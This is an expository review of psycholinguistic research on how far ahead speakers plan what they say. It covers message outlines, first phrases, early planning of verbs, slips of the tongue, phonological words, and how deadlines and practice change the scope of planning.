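A better test is to change something that matters only at the end of the sentence and see whether it affects what speakers do at the beginning. Konopka did this in the 2025 study that the tailor example comes from. Fifty-one students at the University of Aberdeen, all native English speakers, each described 64 pictured events, using one sentence per event, mixed in with 106 other pictures. Konopka asked the students to speak as quickly as possible, but to make clear which characters they meant.

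Each event had four versions, and each speaker saw only one of them.

| What the picture showed | Expected end of the sentence |
|---|---|
| The tailor cutting a plain dress | "the dress" |
| The tailor cutting a dress with sleeves | "the dress" |
| The tailor cutting a long dress, with a shorter one nearby | "the long dress" |
| The tailor cutting a dress with sleeves, with a sleeveless one nearby | "the dress with sleeves" |

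The tailor and the cutting are the same in all four, so a speaker who plans linearly has no reason to consider the second dress until they have found the words for "The tailor is cutting". A speaker with a rough outline should notice early that there are two dresses, but needn't yet work out how to tell them apart. If the early message is detailed, speakers should also spend extra time on the dress when they will have to mention its sleeves.

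Konopka collected 2,540 usable descriptions and analysed 1,885 of them. Nearly all the others had the wrong structure or an unexpected ending. Of the analysed descriptions, 983 were of pictures with one possible object and 902 were of pictures with two.

Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, speakers looked less at the tailor and more at the dress being cut if there was a second dress nearby. In Konopka's statistical model, the second dress lowered the odds of a look at the tailor by about 45 per cent. Speakers hardly ever looked straight at the second dress in this period, so they presumably noticed it out of the corner of the eye. They began to speak after about two seconds on average, and the second dress delayed them by about 156 milliseconds. These results are strong evidence against the strict linear account, at least for sentences like these.

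The sleeves also attracted early looks and delayed speech by about 150 milliseconds. But both effects were about as large when there was only one dress and nobody had to mention the sleeves, so the cause was probably that a dress with sleeves is more complicated to look at. If speakers had been working out "with sleeves" before they started, the delay should have been longer when they needed the phrase. Konopka's estimate of this extra delay is minus 39 milliseconds with a standard error of 101, which is compatible with either no extra delay or one of 150 milliseconds.

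Eye movements provide better evidence that speakers left the detail for later. When the object was hard to name, speakers looked less at the tailor early on if the sentence needed only a short adjective such as *long*, but more if it needed a longer phrase such as "with sleeves". Konopka interprets this to mean that speakers quickly judged how hard the object would be to describe and put off the difficult cases. If so, the early message would include the dress and some indication that it needs distinguishing, but not the feature that distinguishes it.

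A picture with a second dress also contains one more object, so clutter might explain the effect. A version with an irrelevant extra object, such as a chair, would have helped to separate clutter from the need to distinguish the two dresses. But clutter alone would probably distract people only briefly, and this effect lasted. Between 600 and 1,800 milliseconds, when speakers would normally be looking at the tailor to find the word for him, they still looked at him less if there were two dresses, although they were about to say the same two words.

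Konopka also warns that the result may not hold for every kind of detail. The sleeves had nothing to do with the cutting, and speakers might have dealt with them sooner if they had affected which verb to use.

### Planning the answer to a question

In conversation, part of the message is often settled before the speaker's turn begins, because somebody has asked a question. Konopka studied how this affects planning in the earlier experiments of *Encoding actions and verbs*. In the first, 30 Dutch speakers described pictures of 78 events, such as a tiger scratching a photographer. Before each picture they heard "What is happening?", "What is the tiger doing?" or "What is happening with the photographer?"

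Konopka first needed to know how much each character in a picture revealed about the action, so another group of people guessed the action with one character hidden behind a grey oval. For a picture of a boxer punching a cheerleader, all the guesses were right when only the boxer was visible, and 23 per cent were right when only the cheerleader was. For a picture of a bird puncturing a hot-air balloon, none were right when only the bird was visible, and 75 per cent were right when only the balloon was.

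If speakers begin with the action, they should look early at whichever character reveals it, even if the sentence mentions that character last. They did so within the first 400 milliseconds, although the preference was small. On the linear account, speakers about to say "The bird" have no reason to look at the balloon first.

The question had a larger effect later. After "What is happening?", speakers looked mainly at the tiger and turned to the photographer about 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. After "What is the tiger doing?", they said the same sentence, "The tiger is scratching the photographer", but divided their gaze between the two characters without favoring the tiger until they started speaking, at about 1,200 milliseconds. They then looked mostly at the photographer. They also started speaking about half a second sooner than after the first question. They already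 knew from the question whom the sentence was about and what word to use, so they could go straight to the action and the verb.

So two people can say the same sentence after preparing it differently. The question also largely determined whether the answer was active or passive. Every answer about the tiger was active, and nearly all those about the photographer were passive, such as "The photographer is being scratched by the tiger".

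This kind of preparation seems to help much less when it concerns the end of the sentence. In *Accessibility of Referent Information Influences Sentence Planning*, by Ganushchak, Konopka and Chen (2017), people heard a two-sentence story and then described a picture, such as one of a frog catching a fly. Mentioning the frog in the story changed how speakers planned "The frog catches the fly", but mentioning the fly did not affect the timing. The researchers concluded that planning before speech is highly incremental.

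This result is compatible with the tailor study because the two experiments measured different things. Ganushchak and colleagues made the last character easier to think of and name, which should let speakers start sooner only if they do that work before speaking. Konopka changed whether speakers needed to distinguish the last object from others. A speaker could know from the start that something is being caught, and even that it is a fly, before doing the work that the story made easier.

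### Adding to a message already under way

The outline isn't always complete when people start to speak. To find out how late speakers can add to it, Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus tracked when they noticed something new that had to go into the sentence. Eighteen pairs of friends sat at separate computers, each showing the same twelve pictures in different positions. One picture was highlighted on the speaker's screen, and the speaker had to tell the other person to click on it. If it was a small triangle and the screen also contained a large one, "the triangle" would be ambiguous, so the speaker had to mention its size. With twelve pictures to search, speakers often noticed the other triangle late, and the researchers used the moment they first looked at it to estimate when they knew that size mattered.

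The timing of this look was closely related to what speakers said. Those who fluently said "the small triangle" had first looked at the large triangle about 600 milliseconds before starting to speak, on average. Those who said something like "the triangle, uh, small one" had first looked at it about 90 milliseconds after starting. They had begun speaking with an incomplete message and had to add the size afterward.

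Other targets were squares with small shapes inside them, which speakers usually described with phrases such as "the square with small triangles". Here *small* is the fourth word, and speakers could notice the contrast much later and still speak fluently. When they did, they first looked at the contrasting picture only 34 milliseconds before they began, on average, so they typically found out that size mattered at about the moment they said *the*. People who said "the square with triangles, uh, small ones" first looked about 900 milliseconds after they began.

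The times speakers took to start talking support this. For simple triangles, they took about 485 milliseconds longer to start when they put *small* before the noun than when they added it as a repair. For the squares, the difference was 44 milliseconds, too small to be reliable. Speakers who were going to say "the square with small triangles" seem to have usually left the size until after they had started.

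A speaker's first look at the contrasting shape is an imperfect measure of when they know about it. In 22 fluent descriptions the speaker never looked at that shape, yet 15 of them mentioned size. Some of these speakers may have seen it out of the corner of the eye. Others may have got into the habit of mentioning size, since people did so in 27 per cent of descriptions when there was no contrast. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus ran a second experiment with more than nine hundred different objects, partly to make such habits less likely. In that experiment, speakers who looked late sometimes hesitated, with phrases like "thee, uh, small horse", as if to gain time to fit the adjective in.

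Brown-Schmidt and Konopka later found similar evidence. In 2008 they compared English, which puts the adjective before the noun ("the small butterfly"), with Spanish, which puts it after (*la mariposa pequeña*). Spanish speakers added the size to their message later. In 2015 they reported that people describing two things in one phrase could fluently add new information after they had started talking.

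The task was designed to make information arrive late, so these results show what people can do in that situation. In the tailor study, speakers saw the tailor and both dresses together and immediately noticed that they needed to distinguish the dresses. The findings are consistent with each other if speakers normally form as much of an outline as they easily can, then fill in or extend it while talking. How easily they can add a late detail depends on where the grammar puts it. Speakers can add "small" without disruption partway through "the square with small triangles", but once they have said "the triangle", they have to repair the phrase to add it.

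### Whether words help to decide what is meant

In Levelt's model, speakers pass on a message in fragments, but each fragment exists before the words that express it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised this view in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He argued that if a thought must be finished before any words exist, something must have composed it, and he suspected that such models rely on a "Central Meaner", an inner author who already knows what to say. He proposed instead that many candidate words and phrases become active at once and compete to be spoken. A vague aim favours some of them, but the available words also shape the aim. What the speaker means becomes definite only as one combination wins, so people would sometimes find out what they think by hearing themselves say it.

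A colleague might say of a talk, "The first half was very clear." In Levelt's account, he judges that it was clear and then finds the word. In Dennett's account, the word *clear* might come to mind partly because people so often say it about talks, and he ends up saying the first half was clear when he only wanted to be encouraging. If this happens often, whether a remark is true depends partly on which words were easiest to find.

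The eye-movement studies mostly support Levelt. Speakers seem to work out what is happening before they look for words, and they notice a second dress long before they mention either one. Brown-Schmidt's results show that speakers don't always settle the whole message before they start talking, but Levelt never claimed they do. In those experiments, the speaker saw a large triangle and then said *small*, so the new part of the message was still an idea before it was put into words.

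Two other findings are more favourable to Dennett. Gleitman and colleagues could change whom a sentence was about by drawing the speaker's eye. Levelt treats the choice of perspective as part of the message, so this shows that an accident can shape the message, although this one affected attention and didn't involve a word. In Konopka's question experiments, after "What is happening?", speakers made the character performing the action the subject in 79 per cent of sentences if it was easy to name, and in 73 per cent if it was hard to name. How easily a word comes to mind may therefore help to decide what the sentence is about. But the difference is small, and a character can be hard to name because it is hard to recognise, in which case the effect could arise before any words are involved.

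None of this tests the cases Dennett cares about most. When people describe a picture of a tiger scratching a photographer, the experimenter has already chosen what there is to say, so the words that come to mind can have little effect on the content. A fairer test would be to make certain words come to mind more easily, for instance by having people read them in an unrelated task, and then ask for an opinion they hadn't formed yet. Levelt's order would hold here too if only their wording changed, but Dennett would be at least partly right if they ended up making different claims.

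### Planning the course of a talk

Macroplanning, Levelt's term for choosing what to say, also includes ordering the messages in a longer stretch of talk, such as an account of a meeting. People usually describe events in the order they happened, but many subjects have no natural order. In some of Levelt's experiments, people described networks of coloured dots joined by lines. When a line forked, they tended to describe the shorter branch first, which meant they didn't have to remember the fork for as long. To do this they had to compare the branches before describing either, so they were looking more than one sentence ahead.

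A plan for a talk can be much vaguer than a message. A speaker may know that criticism will come after praise without having decided what the criticism will be. Being unprepared at one level is therefore weak evidence of being unprepared at the other. A speaker can know where a story is going but not how the current sentence will end, or have a complete sentence ready but no idea what to say after it.

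Apart from the networks, nearly all the evidence here concerns single messages. Ganushchak and colleagues note that support for incremental planning has come mainly from individual sentences produced out of context. The speakers were describing pictures, so they didn't have to decide what to talk about or worry about anyone's feelings. The pairs of friends in Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus's study did talk to each other, but only about triangles and horses.

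If speakers form outlines in ordinary conversation as they do when describing pictures, the colleague who begins "The first half" probably already knows that he is going to praise it. His difficulty starts with the next sentence, and these experiments didn't measure whether speakers plan that far ahead.

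## How many words, how much grammar and which sounds are ready at the first word

A speaker who has the outline of a message about a tailor cutting a dress still has to choose the words, build the sentence structure and prepare the sounds. The speaker could finish all of this before saying "The tailor", or do only what is needed for those two words.

At the speed of ordinary conversation, people must usually be preparing at least the next word or two while they talk. How much further ahead they plan differs for grammar, words and sounds.

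### The first phrase

In 1981 Levelt and Maassen asked people to describe moving shapes. People took longer to start "The circle and the square move up" than "The circle moves up and the square moves up". The first sentence is shorter, but its opening phrase is longer because it names both shapes before the verb. This suggests that people were preparing the opening phrase before they spoke. If they had been preparing the whole sentence, the longer one should have taken more time to start.

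Smith and Wheeldon (1999) made the comparison fairer by keeping the sentences the same length. Their participants saw three objects side by side that moved up or down, and described the scene from left to right. On average, people started sentences like "The dog and the foot move above the kite" 77 milliseconds later than sentences like "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". Speakers would start both equally fast if they prepared only one word, since both begin with "the dog", or if they prepared the whole clause, since both are single clauses with the same three nouns. The delay makes sense if speakers prepare the first phrase, which has two nouns in the slower sentence and one in the faster.

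Speakers also seem to do some work on later parts of a sentence before they start talking. In another comparison, people started two-clause sentences such as "The cup and the hat move up and the chair moves down" 142 milliseconds later than one-clause sentences such as "The cup and the hat move up". The two-clause sentences also described more objects, so part of this delay may be time spent looking at them.

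The same problem affects the estimate for the first phrase. In the one-clause sentences, a second noun in the first phrase delayed speech by 195 milliseconds, but it also made the whole sentence longer. In the two-clause sentences, which had three nouns either way, the delay was 78 milliseconds. That is almost the same as in the first comparison, and it is probably the better estimate of how much a longer first phrase delays speech.

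People might also see two objects that move together as a group, which could slow them down for reasons unrelated to grammar. Martin, Crowther and colleagues (2010) tested this by asking people just to name the pictures from left to right, and the delay disappeared. Another possible explanation for the delay was that the verb in these experiments was nearly always *move*, so speakers who prepare two content words before starting would already have had the verb ready in "The dog moves". When Martin and colleagues varied the verbs, people were still slower to start sentences that began with a two-noun phrase.

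A study by Martin, Miller and Vu (2004) suggests that the extra work concerns what words mean more than how they sound. They tested two people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Longer first phrases were especially hard for the one who had trouble keeping word meanings in memory, but not for the one who had trouble keeping sounds in memory.

### What counts as a phrase

In "The cup above the hat is blue", the subject contains a smaller phrase, "above the hat", that says which cup the speaker means. Allum and Wheeldon (2007), in *Planning scope in spoken sentence production*, found that English speakers started this sentence about 100 milliseconds sooner than "The cup and the hat are blue". The speakers evidently didn't prepare the whole subject in both cases. They might have been preparing the subject's main noun, *cup*, or whichever small phrase came first, and in English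 the first phrase is the one that contains the main noun.

In Japanese, a modifying phrase comes before the noun it modifies, so the first phrase of a sentence may not name what the sentence is about. To say that the clock above the horse is red, a Japanese speaker uses the order "horse above clock red is". Allum and Wheeldon kept the number of nouns in the subject constant and varied how many were in the opening phrase. Each extra noun in that phrase delayed speech by about 50 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were therefore preparing the phrase they would say first, even though the sentence was about something else.

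Allum and Wheeldon call this unit a functional phrase, the smallest part of the sentence with its own role in the message, such as naming a thing or giving its location. In "The cup and the hat are blue", "the cup and the hat" is one functional phrase because the two nouns together name what is blue. "The cup above the hat" is two, since "above the hat" gives the cup's location.

Allum and Wheeldon (2009), in *Scope of Lexical Access in Spoken Sentence Production*, tested whether speakers choose all the words in the first phrase before speaking or only work out its structure. They showed people one of the two pictures for a second before the full display appeared. This preview should help people start sooner only if they need the picture's name, or at least need to recognise the object, before they speak. In a preliminary test, previewing the first picture saved 210 milliseconds and previewing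 its printed name saved 195, so the picture probably brought the word to mind too.

Without a preview, Japanese speakers took 1,084 milliseconds to start saying the equivalent of "The dog and the vase are red". Seeing the dog early cut this by 122 milliseconds, and seeing the vase early cut it by 48. English speakers also benefited from a preview of either noun. With subjects like "The fork above the dog", speakers benefited only from a preview of the noun that came first in their language, which was *fork* in English and *dog* in Japanese.

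Japanese also has a looser way of joining nouns, similar to an open-ended list. When Allum and Wheeldon used the same pictures to prompt speakers to use it, only a preview of the first noun helped this time. This makes it unlikely that speakers had earlier prepared both nouns just because the two pictures had the same colour.

Smith and Wheeldon (2001) found similar results for grammatical structure. In their experiments, people started a sentence sooner if they had just used the same structure, but only when the repeated structure was a two-noun phrase at the start. So speakers seem to build the first phrase's structure before they speak.

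### One word at a time

Other experiments suggest that speakers choose only the first noun before they start speaking. In Griffin (2001), people described three pictures with sentences of the form "The A and the B are above the C". People take longer to name an object that has several plausible names, such as a schooner, which could be called a *ship*, *boat* or *sailboat*. They started the sentence later if the first object had several names, but the number of names for the second or third object made no difference. Griffin concluded that fluent speakers often choose their nouns one by one.

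Zhao and Yang (2016), in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, looked for the same pattern in brain activity. People name pictures more slowly when every picture in a series belongs to one category, such as zoo animals, probably because the related words compete. Zhao and Yang recorded the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes while Chinese speakers either named two objects together, as in "The chair and the boat are both red", or used the second to locate the first, as in "The chair above the boat is red". Because speech movements disturb such recordings, the researchers analysed only the first 600 milliseconds after the pictures appeared.

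People started speaking later, and their brain potentials changed, when the first nouns in a series all came from one category. Neither effect appeared when the second nouns shared a category, even for "The chair and the boat", which Allum and Wheeldon would count as one functional phrase. A missing effect is weaker evidence than a positive one, but the conditions favoured planning ahead, because speakers used the same structure throughout each series and saw the same few pictures repeatedly.

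These results may be consistent with the evidence that people plan in phrases, because preparing a phrase involves several tasks. The speaker has to notice that two things belong together, recognise each of them, plan a structure with two nouns and choose both words. Griffin's method and the category method are mainly sensitive to the last task, while onset latency includes the time for all of them. Before starting to speak, a speaker could plan the structure of the whole phrase and choose *dog*, but do only part of the work on *vase*. This would also explain why a preview of the vase saved less than half as much time as a preview of the dog. Zhao and Yang point out that the preview may have helped people recognise the second object rather than find its name.

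The best evidence for this compromise comes from Wheeldon, Ohlson and colleagues (2013), in *Lexical availability and grammatical encoding scope during spoken sentence production*. Their speakers took longer to start with a three-noun phrase than with a two-noun phrase. But seeing the third object early didn't help them start sooner, even when they knew it would come third. They had apparently planned a place for the third noun without choosing the word. The thesis *Planning scope in spoken and written sentence production* reports a similar division in both speech and writing, so it doesn't depend on the physical movements of speaking.

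It is less certain how much of the delay comes from building the structure. Zhao, Alario and Yang, in *Grammatical planning scope in sentence production*, studied the difference in delay between "The flower and the house" and "The flower above the house". The difference disappeared when people had seen both pictures beforehand but didn't yet know which structure they would need. This suggests that people spent the extra time on the objects and their names, which is hard to reconcile with the three-noun result.

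The number of words that speakers choose in advance can also change. *Planning ahead* (Konopka, 2011) found signs that people had already chosen *saw* before starting to say "The axe and the saw", but only if they had just used another sentence that opened with two nouns. *Grammatical encoding for speech production*, a 2023 review, concludes that the evidence on how people plan grammatical structure is more consistent than the evidence on how they plan words.

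### Verbs prepared out of order

In the evidence so far, speakers prepare the parts of a sentence roughly in the order they say them, but verbs are a likely exception. In Levelt's model, the verb's memory entry determines which character becomes the subject, so a speaker would need the verb before deciding whether to make *tailor* the subject. *Word Order and Voice Influence the Timing of Verb Planning* cites early evidence from Lindsley, who found that people took longer to start speaking when they had to say a subject and a verb than when they had to name only the subject.

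Schriefers, Teruel and Meinshausen (1998) tested whether speakers choose a verb before they start a sentence. They used German, in which the words that introduce a description can put its verb at the beginning or the end. Speakers described pictures, such as a man emptying a bucket, while seeing a distractor verb. A distractor related in meaning to the speaker's verb delayed speech only when the speaker's verb came first. When the verb came later, people apparently started saying "the man" before they had chosen *empties*. This is a problem for any theory in which speakers must always choose the verb before the subject.

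Momma and colleagues have since found that how early speakers plan the verb depends on the first noun's role in the event. In Japanese, which allows either the subject or the object to come first, a related distractor verb delayed the start of sentences that began with the object, but not those that began with the subject. In English, it delayed passive sentences but not active ones. Speakers seem to plan the verb early when they begin with something that undergoes the event, like the dress in "The dress is being cut by the tailor".

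The same distinction exists between sentences that look alike. Many linguists treat the doctor as performing the action in "The doctor is sleeping" but as undergoing it in "The doctor is floating". Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2018) found that a distractor related to *float* delayed the start of the floating sentence. A distractor related to *sleep* didn't delay the start of the sleeping sentence, but it made people slower to say "The doctor is". People seemed to choose *floating* before they spoke and *sleeping* while they were speaking.

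In these sentences, the noun and verb are almost next to each other. In *Beyond linear order*, Momma and Ferreira (2021) studied sentences with another noun between them, such as "The octopus below the spoon is boiling". Speakers who need *boiling* early could prepare every word up to it, including *spoon*, or they could prepare *boiling* first and leave *spoon* for later.

Sixty students in California saw pictures with two octopuses. One was boiling and the other was swimming, each with an object above it, and a red arrow showed which octopus to describe. A distractor word appeared 150 milliseconds before the picture. It was related to the verb, like *melt*, to the second noun, like *knife*, or to neither. The researchers timed the start of *octopus* as well as the start of *the*, because speakers sometimes stretch *the* while still preparing.

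Distractors related to *boil* delayed *octopus* by 72 milliseconds. Distractors related to *spoon* caused no reliable delay there, but people took about 54 milliseconds longer to say "below the", just before they needed the noun. The order of preparation was therefore different from the order of the words:

1. The speaker chooses *octopus* and *boil*, and starts to speak.
2. While saying "below the", the speaker chooses *spoon*.
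3. The speaker says *spoon*, and then "is boiling" with a verb chosen several words earlier.

This agrees with Allum and Wheeldon's finding that English speakers put off planning the second noun in "The cup above the hat". It also uses memory efficiently, since the speaker holds only the one later word that the subject depends on, not the words in between.

The delay for *boil* appeared again in another group of 60 students and was about 81 milliseconds. It was weak or absent when the distractor appeared with the picture or after it. That fits the idea that speakers choose the verb very early, but it also means the main result depends on one particular timing. The delay for *spoon* appeared in all three experiments that tested it.

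The evidence about verbs like *swim* is weaker. Momma and Ferreira expected speakers to choose them late, but most of their experiments showed no reliable effect of the distractors at any point in the sentence. When people described the same events with short sentences such as "The octopus is swimming", related distractors made them start later for both kinds of verb. So speakers may sometimes prepare *swimming* early too, at least when no other phrase comes between it and the subject. The students had studied the pictures with the sentences and practised describing them, which probably made every verb easier to find than it would be in conversation.

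Momma and Yoshida (2021), in *Syntax guides sentence planning*, compare two explanations for why speakers would need *boil* earlier than *swim*. The explanation based on meaning is that what happens to something in an event depends heavily on which event it is, while being the one who acts is much the same from verb to verb. The explanation based on grammar is that a verb determines whether there is an object and of what kind, so that *devour* requires one and *eat* doesn't, but it doesn't determine the subject in this way. Momma and Yoshida favour the grammatical explanation.

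The argument from commitment is stronger when speakers choose the verb early. A speaker who has already chosen *boiling* when saying "The octopus" knows what the sentence will claim, and has left open only how to say which octopus it is. A speaker who begins "The tailor" may not have chosen a verb yet but, according to the experiments on message planning, probably has the event in mind.

### Questions that depend on a later clause

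Grammar can connect words that are much further apart. English speakers can say either "Who does the artist think the chef is chasing?" or "Who does the artist think that the chef is chasing?" But they can't use *that* if *who* is the one doing the chasing. They have to say "Who does the artist think is chasing the ballerina?" rather than "Who does the artist think that is chasing the ballerina?"

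In a 2021 experiment, Momma used this restriction to find out when speakers plan the second clause. Before describing a picture with one of these questions, people memorised a sentence such as "The flight attendant thinks that the captain will announce something", either with or without *that*. Sentences with *that* make people more inclined to use the word again. After memorising one, people were slower to start the question that forbids *that*, but not the question that allows it.

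The forbidden *that* would have come after five words, but it delayed the first word. So before saying *who*, speakers must have worked out how it fits into the clause at the end of the question. Knowing only who is chasing whom wouldn't have caused the delay, because *that* adds nothing to the meaning and conflicts only with the grammar.

Momma reconciles this with planning one phrase at a time by using tree-adjoining grammar, a theory in which speakers build sentences from ready-made pieces of structure and can insert one piece into another. Roughly, the speaker first sets up "who is chasing the ballerina", then inserts "does the artist think" to get "who does the artist think is chasing the ballerina". The speaker can therefore plan the structure through to the end of the sentence before having most of the words ready.

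### What slips show about distance

Slips of the tongue suggest that speakers prepare words further ahead than sounds. Garrett observed in 1975 that when whole words swap places, they often move further than single sounds do. In "wheels on a light", two words separate the ones that swapped. Sounds usually move to a neighbouring word. A speaker who meant to say "filter cigarette" began with "sil", putting the first sound of *cigarette* at the start of *filter*.

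Two items can swap places only if both are available at the same time and at the same stage. *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* describes Garrett's model as a frame-and-slot model. In this model, speakers first assign words to places in the sentence structure. Several words are available during this step, so one noun can end up in another noun's place. Speakers fill in the sounds later and for a shorter stretch of the sentence, so a sound can move only a short distance.

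If this is right, a misplaced word should take on the ending and stress that suit its new position, because the speaker hasn't prepared its sounds yet. *How far do we look ahead while speaking?* (Nooteboom, 1995) gives the example of a Dutch speaker who meant to say "duurder dan een nieuwe" ("more expensive than a new one") but said "nieuwer dan een dure" ("newer than an expensive one"). The comparative ending stayed in its place but changed from *-der* to *-er*, the correct form for *nieuw*.

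Nooteboom also counted how far speakers must have looked ahead to make such errors. Of 147 Dutch and German slips in which a word or part of a word came too early, 59 per cent required looking more than one word ahead, and 13 per cent required looking at least four words ahead. Of 1,057 slips in which a sound came too early, about 35 per cent required looking more than one word ahead, as did 36 per cent in a smaller collection of English sound slips. Nooteboom concluded that speakers often plan three or four words in a row, although they more typically look that far ahead when choosing words than when preparing sounds.

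Because slips are unusual, Nooteboom looked for similar evidence in fluent speech. In a common Dutch intonation pattern, the speaker's pitch rises on one stressed word and falls on a later one. Anyone who makes the rise without the fall must already know that another stressed word is coming. In a collection of 750 spontaneous utterances, about one in twelve had a rise and fall that required looking more than one word ahead. Speakers may have looked ahead in the other utterances too, but many of those gave them no opportunity to use the pattern this way.

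The counts of slips have a similar limit. Each slip shows only the minimum the speaker had prepared, so the speaker may have planned further ahead. But planning far ahead may itself make slips more likely, in which case collections of slips would overrepresent it.

### How many sounds are ready

Levelt proposed that speakers need to prepare the sounds of only one phonological word before they start talking. A phonological word is a stressed word and the unstressed words that attach to it in pronunciation. In "The cup and the hat", "the cup and the" can form one phonological word, although it is written as four words.

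Meyer (1996) compared how far ahead people plan words and sounds by having them name pairs of objects, as in "the arrow and the bag", while giving them distractor words. A distractor related in meaning to either object slowed them down. A distractor that sounded like *arrow* helped them, but one that sounded like *bag* didn't. Before they spoke, they had apparently started choosing both words without preparing the sounds of *bag*.

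Wheeldon and Lahiri (1997) tested Levelt's unit with Dutch sentences. When speakers prepared a sentence and then waited for a signal to say it, they took longer to start if it had more phonological words. When they had to answer straight away, how quickly they started depended on the size of the first phonological word. So people can hold the sounds of a short sentence ready, but they don't usually wait for all of them before speaking.

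The pronunciation of some words depends on the word that follows. The French adjective *grand* normally ends in a silent *d*, but in *grand ami* ("great friend") speakers pronounce a *t* between the two words because *ami* begins with a vowel. They must know how *ami* begins before they finish saying *grand*. English speakers likewise need to know how the next word begins to choose between *a* and *an*.

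Experiments with distractors that sound like a later word have given very different results. *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases* (Michel Lange and Laganaro, 2014) reviews several of them. In one, a distractor that sounded like the last word affected how soon people started saying "The girl kicks the ball". In a series of German experiments, distractors had no effect even when they sounded like the second syllable of the first word.

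Michel Lange and Laganaro suspected part of the disagreement came from averaging over people who plan differently. They asked French speakers to name pictures with phrases such as *grand chat* ("big cat") and *chat rouge* ("red cat"). A distractor that sounded like the first word helped everyone, but one that sounded like the second word helped only people who were generally slow to start speaking. The researchers first noticed this after the fact in a small experiment, then confirmed it with a larger group.

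Wagner and colleagues found a similar difference in choosing words. When people said sentences such as "The frog is next to the mug", a distractor related to *mug* delayed the slow starters much more than the fast ones. Neither study shows whether preparing more makes people start slowly, or whether something else makes them slow and they prepare more as a result. Either way, an average scope of one and a half words could come from some people preparing one word and others preparing two.

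People therefore plan the sounds of speech roughly one word at a time, at least those who start speaking quickly, but they don't plan sentence structure this way. The table shows how far ahead people usually plan at each level when they describe pictures fluently.

| What the speaker prepares | Usual scope when speech begins | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The first phrase, plus any later part that the opening depends on grammatically | "The dog and the foot" starts later than "The dog"; a forbidden *that* delays *who* |
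| Words | The first noun, sometimes with part of the work on the second; also the verb if the subject undergoes the event | Previews help most for the first noun; *melt* delays "The octopus" but *knife* doesn't |
| Sounds | About one phonological word, and more for some speakers | A word that sounds like *arrow* helps with "the arrow and the bag", but one that sounds like *bag* doesn't |

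## What makes speakers plan further ahead or less far

In most of these experiments, people described simple pictures with only a general instruction to be quick. How far ahead they plan changes when they are in more of a hurry, when the sentence is harder or more familiar, and when they speak another language. Speakers seem to control some of this variation.

### Sums with and without a deadline

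The best evidence that speakers can control how far ahead they plan comes from mental arithmetic. An earlier study by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues had suggested that people start to say an answer as soon as they know its first word. French speakers say 25 as "twenty-five", but Dutch speakers say "five and twenty". French speakers answered 56 milliseconds faster when they saw 21 + 4 than when they saw 4 + 21, while Dutch speakers were 51 milliseconds faster with 4 + 21. When people typed their answers, the two groups no longer differed.

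Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, made the sums harder and varied where the answer came in the sentence. They tested 96 American students in three groups. For 21 + 26, one group said only "Forty-seven", another said "Forty-seven is the answer", and the third said "The answer is forty-seven". The third group could have started speaking at once and done the sum while saying "The answer is", which takes about half a second. The first group could have said "forty" while still adding the 1 and the 6.

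The students did neither. The three groups took practically the same time to start speaking, averaging 2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds. A harder tens column delayed them by about 200 milliseconds and a harder units column by 274, wherever the answer came in the sentence. So even the students who said the sum last had worked out both digits before they said "The". When they had to carry, as in 23 + 68, they waited between three and four seconds before speaking. The difficulty of the sum had little consistent effect on how long they then took to say "The answer is".

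In a second experiment, 50 students all answered in the form "The answer is forty-seven", but now they had a deadline. A bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and they heard a loud beep if they hadn't started speaking before it disappeared. The table compares the two experiments for sums of two two-digit numbers without carrying.

| "The answer is" followed by the sum | No deadline | Deadline |
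|---|---|---|
| Average time before speaking | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
| Average length of the sentence | 1,232 ms | 1,771 ms |
| Correct answers | 94% | 96% |

With the deadline, the students did part of the calculation while talking. When the units were hard to add, they took 771 milliseconds to say "the answer is", compared with 729 when the units were easy. They took 524 milliseconds to say the word for the tens, such as *forty*, compared with 435. Hard units also still delayed the start of the sentence, by 26 milliseconds. Ferreira and Swets take this as evidence that people plan some of the end of a sentence even when they have a strong reason not to. But the delay is less than a tenth of what it was without a deadline, so the students may have only begun the addition before speaking.

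Ferreira and Swets conclude that incremental production, or speaking while still planning, is a strategy that the language system allows but doesn't force, and that each speaker has to balance careful preparation against a quick start. Without a deadline, the students chose the slower method and took about 3.5 seconds to prepare and say the answer. With the deadline they took about 2.4 seconds, and they didn't make more errors or say "um" more often. Ferreira and Swets suggest that the faster method is tiring, like running a mile in seven minutes when nine would be comfortable. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the second experiment also included some easier sums and left the problem on the screen while the students spoke.

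The students left part of the message itself for later, starting a sentence about a number before they knew which number it was. This caused them little difficulty, perhaps because "The answer is" fits any sum. To start with "It's just under fifty", they would have needed to know the approximate answer. When Ferreira and Swets let four other students answer with any sentence they liked, all four used the "The answer is" form every time.

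### Practice, difficulty and mental load

Some of the variation in how far ahead speakers plan is probably not deliberate. Konopka argues that some of it follows from how the stages of production fit together, since a speaker can start on the second word early only if the first is easy to find. In her experiment with "The axe and the saw", practice with the structure led people to choose the second noun before speaking only when the first noun was the more common of the two.

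How far ahead speakers plan their message also seems to vary. In Konopka and Meyer's 2014 study, speakers were more likely to consider both characters early when the event was easy to grasp or when they had just used a suitable sentence structure. When one character was especially easy to name, they were more likely to start with that character alone.

The length of the first word matters too, because saying it gives the speaker time to prepare the next one. Zenzi Griffin asked people to name pairs of objects without pausing. They spent longer on the second object before speaking if the first had a short name, such as *wig*, than a long one, such as *windmill*. The effect disappeared when they said "next to" between the two names, presumably because those words gave them enough time to prepare the second.

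Mental load can reduce planning scope, depending on the kind of load. *Planning scope in second language sentence production* (Frinsel and Hartsuiker, 2023) reviews three experiments by Wagner and colleagues, who tested whether people starting to say "The frog is next to the mug" were already choosing the word *mug*. If they were, distractors related to *mug* should delay them. Adding colours to every sentence, as in "the red frog is next to the blue cup", didn't stop people from choosing the second noun early. But when people had to switch between sentences with and without colours, the distractors no longer delayed them, which suggests they weren't choosing that noun as early. Remembering a list of digits or adjectives slowed people down without narrowing their scope.

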